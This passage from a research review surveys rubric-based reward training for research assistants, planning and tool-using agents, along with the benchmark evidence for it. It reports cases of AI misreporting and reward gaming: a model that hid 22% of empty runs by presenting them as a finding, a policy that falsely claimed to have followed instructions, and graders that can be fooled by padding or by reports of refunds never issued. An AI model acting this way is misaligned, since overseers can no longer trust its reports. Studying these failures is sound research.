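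SQAv2, the citation-heavy benchmark, improved first, rising 13.5 points in the first 1,000 updates while the other three rose 1.1 to 4.1. After that, SQAv2 gained only 2.5 more, while HealthBench gained 10.6 and the other two more than 5 each. A separate reward for citations, active for the first 650 updates, may explain part of the early jump. But the researchers split one run into branches with and without the citation reward and found similar results, so the rubric seems to account for much of the gain.

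The researchers tracked training for up to 4,000 updates, as long as *JustRL* ran in mathematics, and describe extended training as crucial. Some scores that looked flat early on rose later. This is the best evidence so far that a rubric reward can keep working for thousands of updates, although the scores came from language-model judges, and a higher training reward did not always mean a higher benchmark score.

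The comparisons with other systems also depend heavily on citations. Tongyi DeepResearch produces none, so it gets no credit for them on SQAv2. Without that benchmark, DR Tulu's lead over Tongyi shrinks from 15.6 points to 6.8, and its 0.7-point lead over OpenAI Deep Research becomes a 2.0-point deficit. Coming that close is still impressive for a small model that costs about $0.002 per question, compared with $1.80 for OpenAI's system.

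Two tests come closer to measuring whether the answers are right. On short questions with known answers, which the reinforcement learning did not include, average accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. For the other test, the researchers worked with medical experts to prepare 47 questions on disease-causing gene variants. DR Tulu was competitive with systems based on GPT-5 and Gemini at supporting its claims and combining its sources, but those systems recovered more of the facts the experts had listed as the answer.

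### Which parts of the method matter

To test where the rubrics should come from, the researchers trained an earlier version of the model for 500 updates with three kinds of fixed rubric:

| Rubric | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 |
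| Specific, written from memory | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 |
| Specific, written after a search | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 |

All three kinds of rubric raised SQAv2 by at least 7 points. On the other benchmarks, rubrics written from memory made the model worse, and rubrics written after searching mostly avoided that decline without adding much improvement. The training questions in these runs were all scientific, which may explain some of the pattern. The runs may also have been too short at 500 updates, since the main run improved late.

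Revising the rubric during training helped less than the method's name suggests. Removing the evolving criteria lowered scores by at most 2 points on average over 2,500 updates, though the gap was still widening. Most of the improvement therefore came from the search that produced the first rubric and from long training. Both versions also beat random rewards, which is reassuring because the policy is a Qwen model, and Qwen models can improve even when rewards are random.

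Using a weaker grader lowered scores surprisingly little. When Qwen3-8B, the policy's own starting model, replaced both GPT models, the average after 1,000 updates was 58.3, compared with 59.6. But 13.0 of the 15.4 points that this version gained across the four benchmarks came from SQAv2, and its DeepResearchBench score rose by only 0.1. Training with a small model as grader seems to improve citation fairly well, but there is much less evidence that it improves the rest of the task.

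### Doing the research before writing the rubric

*Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* puts more work into preparing the rubric. Its method, DR-Rubric, has an agent research each question for up to ten search steps to find what a grader would need to know: the central facts, the points experts dispute and the mistakes models tend to make. A model then turns these notes into short criteria, such as that the answer "should not claim that standard attention is $O(n \log n)$". The reward is the unweighted average of the verdicts on these criteria.

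The paper comes from Fudan University and the social media company Xiaohongshu. NeurIPS accepted it, and the company uses the method in its business, according to 机器之心's *NeurIPS 2026｜小红书 × 复旦大学用DR-Rubric为开放式强化学习构建评分标准* (2026).

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on only 1,000 questions per round. In the last two rows of the table, the policy wrote its own rubrics. The three tests on the right have answer keys.

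| Source of the rubrics | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | LocalSearchBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 69.9 | 39.4 | 36.0 | 50.8 | 73.8 | 81.8 |
| The datasets' own rubrics | 73.2 | 42.6 | 37.1 | 54.3 | 71.5 | 81.0 |
| GPT-5, after research | 73.7 | 43.0 | 37.1 | 54.0 | 74.8 | 80.3 |
| Gemini, after research | 71.7 | 41.5 | 40.0 | 57.3 | 75.0 | 83.8 |
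| The policy, first round | 70.2 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 57.0 | 77.5 | 84.0 |
| The policy, third round | 72.4 | 39.5 | 36.4 | 55.8 | 78.0 | 85.3 |

Rubrics that GPT-5 wrote after searching did about as well on reports as the rubrics that came with the training data. That is useful for questions that have no rubric yet. But the comparison doesn't include rubrics that GPT-5 wrote without searching, so it can't show how much the searching helped. DR Tulu's experiment is better evidence on that point, and it found that searching gave an average advantage of 1.1 points.

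The policy's own rubrics improved exam results but hardly changed scores on DeepResearchBench. Many of these differences are small compared with the noise. The researchers used at most 400 questions per benchmark, so an accuracy near 55% has a margin of error of about 5 points, and DeepResearchBench has only 100 tasks.

The paper also reports beating DR Tulu with far less training data, but the search tools may explain that result. Every model searched the same stored collection of documents so that the comparison would be reproducible. DR Tulu scored 67.1 on ResearchQA and 35.5 on DeepResearchBench there, down from 75.7 and 45.4 in its own paper, and those drops are larger than DR-Rubric's lead.

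The form of the criteria affected what the policy learned to write. GPT-5's criteria averaged about five words and often required a specific number, while those from the datasets averaged 27 words. In one example, two policies sent identical search queries, but the one trained on GPT-5's criteria scored 0.875 and the other 0.5. The first had learned to pull out drug names and test thresholds, while the second wrote a narrative that left some of them out.

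### Research plans graded by a frozen copy

A reader can look up even less of a research plan, because the experiments have not happened yet. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) therefore took their criteria from published papers. For each paper, one language model wrote a research goal, 15 criteria for a good plan and a reference solution. A second model selected the best material and kept ten of the criteria.

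One goal was to improve the instructions given to language models for using software tools. Some criteria repeat requirements from the request, such as full automation of the system. Others come from insights developed in the paper, such as the need to stop revising the instructions before they become overfitted. A plan can meet the second kind of criterion only by anticipating something not stated in the goal.

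The policy was Qwen3-30B, and a frozen copy of it graded the plans using the rubric and reference solution. The grader also had seven general guidelines, including that a plan should be specific, well justified and economical. A criterion counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of these guidelines, so just naming an item shouldn't earn credit. Plans could not exceed 750 words, which removed the usual reward for length.

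For the final test, Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from before and after training. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals, at 45 minutes per comparison, for a total of 225 hours.

| Question | Share preferring the trained policy's plan |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness to an average graduate student | 70.0% |
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
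| More thorough and robust investigation | 72.5% |
| Better expected results if carried out exactly | 73.4% |
| Clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| More feasible, with less needless complexity | 36.4% |

When all three experts agreed, they favoured the trained model on 31 goals and the original model on 2. The average overall score rose modestly, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. These results are still some of the strongest evidence for rubric rewards in any non-verifiable domain, because experts compared the same model before and after training and the length limit rules out the simplest form of padding. The experts also judged 84% of the criteria to be necessary for a good plan.

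The frozen copy's scores rose throughout training, but scores from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger evaluator, stopped tracking them after about 120 updates. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the smaller grader may have wrongly rewarded. The researchers therefore used the checkpoint from update 100. Even before then, the frozen copy rated the plans as increasingly economical in cost and effort, while Claude rated them as less economical over time. The experts' judgment of feasibility agrees with Claude's ratings.

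In smaller experiments with a 4-billion-parameter policy, the reward worked best with both specific criteria and general guidelines. The share of criteria met, as judged by Claude, rose from 12.0% to 29.7% with the full method, but only to 20.9% without the specific criteria and 19.8% without the general guidelines. Supervised training on the reference solutions lowered the share to 3.4%, but those solutions were vague summaries that scored only 24.1%. This result therefore doesn't contradict the finding that supervised training works well on answers chosen with a rubric.

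Training also transferred between fields. A policy trained on medical goals improved by 15% in relative terms on machine-learning goals, and by 17.5% on recent preprints in subjects from physics to economics. On the preprints, it did better than the policy trained on them. Medical papers contain little that would help with a physics experiment, so the policy probably learned general habits, such as giving details and planning for confounders.

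The evidence for transfer is weaker than the evidence from the expert study because the transfer scores came from three language models. On machine-learning plans, the models' majority verdict agreed only modestly with the experts' (a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One of the models, Claude, had also helped select the rubrics and the checkpoint. No medical researchers judged the medical plans.

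### Research work graded by people

Benchmarks with expert-written criteria help show which parts of research remain difficult. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) tests deep research agents against more than 2,500 such criteria, and the project took over 2,800 hours of human work. In November 2025, the leading agents from Google and OpenAI met less than 68% of the criteria on average. They mainly failed by missing context that the question only implied and by reasoning poorly about what they had found, neither of which can be avoided just by looking things up. These systems are now a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

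More recent evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that gave leading models tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) described 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The best two models met 65% of the rubric items. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns that this doesn't mean 65% of the work is done, since models may be meeting the easier items. The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

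Hong and colleagues also found that the models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that need judgment. When they asked Claude Fable 5.1 for a graphic and gave it many examples of Epoch's style, it included too much information to communicate effectively, while an Epoch designer produced a clean, simple chart. In November, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) covered newer models, but none of the six it evaluated met the employee standard, including the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results.

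These results show that a model can lead a benchmark index and still fall short of an employer's standard, so a higher score on ResearchQA or DeepResearchBench doesn't by itself mean the reports are good enough to use. The results do not isolate the effect of rubric training, because the models differ in size, data and every stage of training, and Epoch did not compare versions trained with and without rubrics.

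Models can also be better at designing studies than at choosing questions. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that in political economy the newest models produce better study designs than those in a leading scholar's published work, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Rubrics taken from finished papers train only study design, because the research goal is already given. Goel and colleagues deliberately left judgments about a question's novelty and value to people.

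### Whether better plans lead to better research

Goel and colleagues did not carry out any of the plans, so their study shows only that experts expect the trained policy's plans to give better results if someone follows them exactly. The experts also found these plans less feasible and slightly less clear. This is a reason to doubt that the results would be better in practice, since a student might abandon the better plan halfway but finish the simpler one.

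Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, illustrate how hard it can be to turn an idea into a result. They asked frontier models to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen. The agents ran their own experiments, using thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the human researchers' improvement. The study did not compare highly rated plans with poorly rated ones, so it doesn't show whether ratings predict success.

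A direct test would randomly assign research teams plans that the model wrote before or after training, give every team the same time and budget, and have reviewers judge the results without knowing the source of each plan. Machine learning is the obvious field to start in, since many of its experiments take days and need only computers. The test should count abandoned projects as well as finished ones, because plans that are too complicated to complete would otherwise drop out of the comparison.

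## Agents that use tools over many steps

An agent calls tools to search a database, edit a file or send an email, reads the results and decides what to do next, often for dozens of steps. Judging a research plan means predicting what would happen if someone followed it, but an agent carries out its own plan and usually produces a result that a program can check. For example, the program can look for a refund in a shop's records or run a test suite on edited code.

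Much of the rest of an agent's work is as hard to check as advice or fiction. A program can confirm that an email was sent, but not that it was clear and tactful. It also can't easily check whether the agent reached a correct result by a sound method.

Surge AI gives an example from CoreCraft, its simulated computer shop. An employee asks whether a customer can still return a workstation. The shop accepts returns for 21 days after delivery, and the date is December 1. The order record shows the package arrived, but not when. GPT-5.2 looked in the shipping records and found a delivery date of November 13, which left the customer a few more days. Gemini 3 Flash apparently took the delivery date to be November 5, based on the shipment's ID, ship-251105-676, and wrote an email telling the customer the return window had closed.

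### One score for many steps

If the package had arrived on November 5, Gemini's guess would have led to the right answer. A reward based on that answer would then have reinforced guessing as strongly as it would have reinforced looking up the date. This credit problem arises because a single score at the end of a long task doesn't show which steps contributed to it.

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. When an attempt contains 29 good steps and one fatal mistake, the update makes all 30 less likely. With enough attempts, the good steps should become more likely overall because they also appear in successful attempts, but this takes longer when tasks have more steps.

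Long tasks also produce more ties between attempts. If an agent takes $n$ steps and gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability $p^n$. At $p=0.9$ and $n=30$ that is 4.2%, so about half of groups of 16 attempts contain no success, and a pass-or-fail reward provides no learning signal in those groups. A rubric gives partial credit, so an attempt that meets 28 of 30 criteria ranks above one that meets 15. Mehta and colleagues argue in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* that this makes credit assignment more precise. Partial credit does separate better attempts from worse ones, but GRPO still credits every step within an attempt equally.

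Lu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevance to Utility*, try to limit how much training penalizes good steps in failed attempts, using a search system at the Chinese company Tencent. They reinforce attempts that score above the group's average in the usual way. When an attempt scores below average, they train the policy to imitate the group's best attempt instead of pushing it away from every step in the weaker one. This protects the good steps, but the policy also learns any bad steps in the best attempt.

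### Training in a simulated company

CoreCraft contains more than 2,500 records, including orders, warranties and company policies, and has 23 tools for searching and changing them. Experts wrote the tasks and rubrics. A typical criterion requires the response to identify that a power supply is too weak for the customer's graphics card.

In *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6 as an agent in a simulated company. GLM 4.6 is an open-weight model with 357 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active at a time. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* presents the same run alongside its instruction-following results. The agent made one pass through 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. Every attempt had its own copy of the company, so changes to the records didn't affect other attempts. GPT-5-mini graded the agent's final response, and the reward was the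 share of criteria the response met.

On 150 held-out tasks, the share on which the agent met every criterion rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, or by about 17 tasks. The agent also improved on benchmarks from other teams:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, simple function calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| BFCL, several function calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail, customer service | 68.7% | 76.1% |
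| Toolathlon, average over three runs | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| Toolathlon, solved in all three runs | 9.3% | 17.6% |

Toolathlon is the most informative of these. Its 108 tasks cover 32 applications and include managing servers and grading coursework, which have little to do with selling computer parts. It also checks results by executing code, so an agent that had only learned to produce what GPT-5-mini overrates would be unlikely to improve. Few evaluations of rubric rewards differ this much from the grader used in training. The agent also became more reliable, solving 19 tasks in all three runs, up from 10, and its average number of turns per task rose from 27.9 to 33.2.

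It is less clear that the rubrics caused the gain. The study has no run with a different reward, and Mehta and colleagues leave comparisons with simpler rubrics and simpler environments to future work. A thousand realistic tasks give a model good practice in using tools, so a pass-or-fail reward or supervised training on the best attempts might have produced much of the same gain. Spurious gains are less of a concern because GLM 4.6 is not a Qwen model.

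The reward also does not check whether the agent did what it reports. The grader marks the final response, so an agent could in principle earn credit for reporting a refund it never issued. A program could detect this by comparing the report with the database.

Most of the criteria described are facts about the simulated company, and they include the correct answer. The result is therefore good evidence that a language model can replace hand-written checking code when an expert supplies the facts, but weaker evidence about tact or judgment. Mehta and colleagues found that the trained agent's emails were better organized, but they based this only on their own reading of paired examples.

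### How far later models have raised the pass rate

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* gives Claude Opus 4.6's 30.8% as the strongest public CoreCraft result, but Surge AI had already reported a score above 40% for GPT-5.2 at maximum reasoning effort when it launched the benchmark. An early version of Surge AI's *Leaderboards* lists that model at 42.6%.

Newer models score much higher on CoreCraft. In the current rankings, which appear with Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmarks, Claude Fable 5.1 leads at 77.4%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.4%. The size of the increase is uncertain because Surge AI has added tasks before and doesn't say whether the tasks have changed.

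A high score on CoreCraft also doesn't guarantee skill at other office work. Inkling 2 Small ranks third on CoreCraft with 71.8%, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 70.8%, but on Surge AI's finance benchmark it scores 14.3% and Sonnet 5.5 scores 40.5%. Training on tasks like CoreCraft's could produce this pattern, but we can't tell from the rankings whether it did. On 50 professional tax assignments, the best model meets at least 95% of the rubric in only 10.8% of its attempts.

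### Comparing rubrics with software tests

Researchers can check rubric scores for software against tests, but in medicine or fiction they can check them only against human judgments, which often conflict. If rubrics can't identify working code, there is little reason to trust them in fields without such tests.

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, made this comparison on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with hidden tests. Their method has four steps:

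1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the code for up to 30 turns, without access to the hidden tests or the real fix.
2. It writes a rubric covering the size of the change, the requirements, shortcuts such as weakening tests, and behaviour when the code runs. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3.
3. GPT-5 reads a proposed fix, called a patch, and marks each criterion as met or not met, without running any code.
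4. The patch with the highest weighted score wins.

The researchers had two Qwen models write 16 patches for each problem. The table gives the share of problems on which the chosen patch passed the hidden tests.

| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by Claude | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5's direct judgment, no rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
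| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| The hidden tests themselves | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The rubric achieved 63% of the possible improvement over random choice for one model and 56% for the other, compared with 50% and 41% for direct judgment by an LLM. So rubrics are useful and moderately better than direct judgment, but clearly inferior to real tests.

Much of that margin comes from exploring the code. When Claude wrote the rubric from the problem description alone, the results fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder. That puts the rubric slightly below direct judgment for Qwen3-32B but still above it for Qwen3-Coder. Without seeing the code, Claude might write a rubric that requires a change to "the right code path", but after exploring the code it can name the function. Reference answers improved medical rubrics for a similar reason.

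The choice of rubric writer mattered more than the choice of grader. On Qwen3-Coder's patches, rubrics from the strongest models gave a result of about 54%, while rubrics from Qwen3-32B gave about 43%, not far above random choice. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini as grader lowered the result by 1.6 points, within the margin of error.

Raghavendra and colleagues also report that the rubric score separates passing patches from failing ones with an ROC-AUC of 0.886, meaning that a randomly chosen passing patch outscores a randomly chosen failing one 88.6% of the time. This looks better than the selection results, possibly because of how the figure is calculated. If it pools patches from different problems, a rubric can do well partly by giving high scores to patches for easy problems and low scores to patches for hard ones. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so the selection results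 are a better guide to how the rubric would work as a reward.

Tests can also accept poor patches. In one case, the software library Matplotlib crashed while saving a figure because a required object was missing. A patch that returned an empty box whenever this happened passed the tests but scored low on the rubric. The researchers had GPT-5 review patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 judged 54% of the rubric's objections useful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an unusual input. It judged the other 46% redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise mistaken. The human developers' fixes averaged 0.82 on Claude's rubrics, partly because the rubrics required changes in particular places. In training, such criteria would teach a policy to imitate Claude's preferred solution.

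The study's main limit is that it used rubrics only to select patches. Neither Qwen model had trained against the rubrics, so no patch exploited their weaknesses. Choosing the best of 16 attempts puts far less pressure on a rubric than hundreds of training updates would. Raghavendra and colleagues name reward hacking as a problem for future work. A much stronger check would be to train two copies of a coding agent, one on rubrics and one on tests, and then run the hidden tests on both.

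### Graders that gather evidence

A grader that only reads can miss things that are easy to compute. For instance, language models count words unreliably but can easily write a program that counts them. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, give their grader a Python interpreter. Before giving its verdicts, the grader can run up to three programs to check lengths, formats, forbidden words or arithmetic. It judges relevance and style by reading.

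Their rubrics contain hard rules, which a response must meet, and principles, which the grader scores from 0 to 100. If a response meets $h$ hard rules and its average score on the principles is $\bar{p}$, the reward is

$$r=h+\frac{\bar{p}}{101}$$

The principles together add less than 1, so they cannot outweigh a hard rule. A response that meets three hard rules and scores zero on style gets 3, while one that meets two and has perfect style gets 2.99. If the dose were the only hard rule in the bicarbonate example, an answer with the wrong dose but good working could no longer outscore one with the right dose. But all hard rules count equally, so an answer that met two trivial format rules would still outscore one that met only the dose rule.

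The 4-billion-parameter grader predicted people's preferences more accurately on average than 8-billion-parameter rubric graders that compare responses in pairs, and it produced better policies. Its advantage was clearest on instruction following, where many requirements can be counted. It also writes rubrics differently from those graders and was trained on different data, so the interpreter may account for only part of the improvement.

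Liu and Wang also found that accuracy at predicting human preferences can be misleading. Further training made their rubric writer more accurate, but its rubrics became less like those of experts. When they trained policies with GRPO, the policy trained with the most accurate pairwise grader claimed that it had followed instructions. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether instructions were followed, that policy did worse than the untrained model.

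Liu and Wang's grader marks written replies, but the idea would suit agents well. A grader with access to the shop's database could look for the refund instead of trusting the agent's report. Some evaluations already make similar checks. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes a benchmark of legal work in which three judges mark each document criterion by criterion and also compare it with the task's sources. A document that meets every criterion but contains a material fabrication gets no credit.

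### Search results in Tencent's Yuanbao

The Tencent system is unusual because it serves real users. In Yuanbao Search, a language model writes answers to questions from web documents that three other models choose. The first retrieves about 1,000 candidates, the second ranks them and keeps about 20, and the third selects between three and eight. Lu and colleagues used rubrics to train these three models, but not the one that writes the answer. To make a rubric, they had ChatGPT, Claude and GLM answer the question using live web searches and drew criteria from the answers. They then made the criteria more specific using the top 15 documents from Yuanbao's own search.

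They report that answer quality rose by 8.52% over the existing system. They tested the new system on 5% of traffic for 14 days, sampled 1,000 queries, and had annotators compare the two systems' answers without knowing which was which. The figure is the net preference:

$$\frac{N_{\text{better}}-N_{\text{worse}}}{N_{\text{better}}+N_{\text{same}}+N_{\text{worse}}}$$

The new system won about 85 more comparisons per 1,000 than it lost. If annotators had rated 40% of the pairs as equal, for example, it would have won about 34% and lost about 26%. That is a worthwhile gain for a mature product, and blind human judgments are better evidence than a rubric score. But annotators' preferences don't show whether users got what they needed.

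The result is also weak evidence about reinforcement learning. The retrieval and ranking models were trained by supervised learning on labels that a smaller model assigned using the rubrics. Reinforcement learning was used directly only to train the selection model and to refine the model that assigned the labels. In offline tests of the selection model, the average rubric score for usefulness was 9.45 with the existing system, 9.70 after supervised training, 9.68 with GRPO and 9.73 with GRPO plus imitation of the best attempt. Nearly all of that gain was available without reinforcement learning, much as with medical advice and writing.

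The rubrics seem to have helped. On 2,000 pairs of document sets, a language model agreed with people about which set was better 79.3% of the time with a rubric and 68.7% without one. Removing the criteria for faults lowered agreement to 72.8%, while weighting all criteria equally barely changed it. Medical rubrics that mostly reward including information may lack criteria for faults, which were the most useful kind here.

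### Progress at the frontier and what laboratories disclose

Frontier models are also improving at agentic work that is hard to score, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) for the nonprofit evaluator METR. The report also found faster progress on software tasks with checkable answers. Judgment still lags behind coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a skill that a rubric grader needs whenever a criterion concerns the strength of an argument.

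Like Epoch AI's tests, these findings don't isolate the effect of rubric training. Better pretraining, more verifiable rewards or skills carried over from coding could all have contributed.

Laboratories could clarify this, but they seem to publish little about how they reward their agents. Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2 doesn't isolate what the rubrics added. Tencent, by contrast, explains which models learned from rubrics and gives a separate result for each. The laboratories whose models lead CoreCraft seem to have published nothing comparable, so outsiders can't tell how much of the rise to 77.4% came from rubric rewards.
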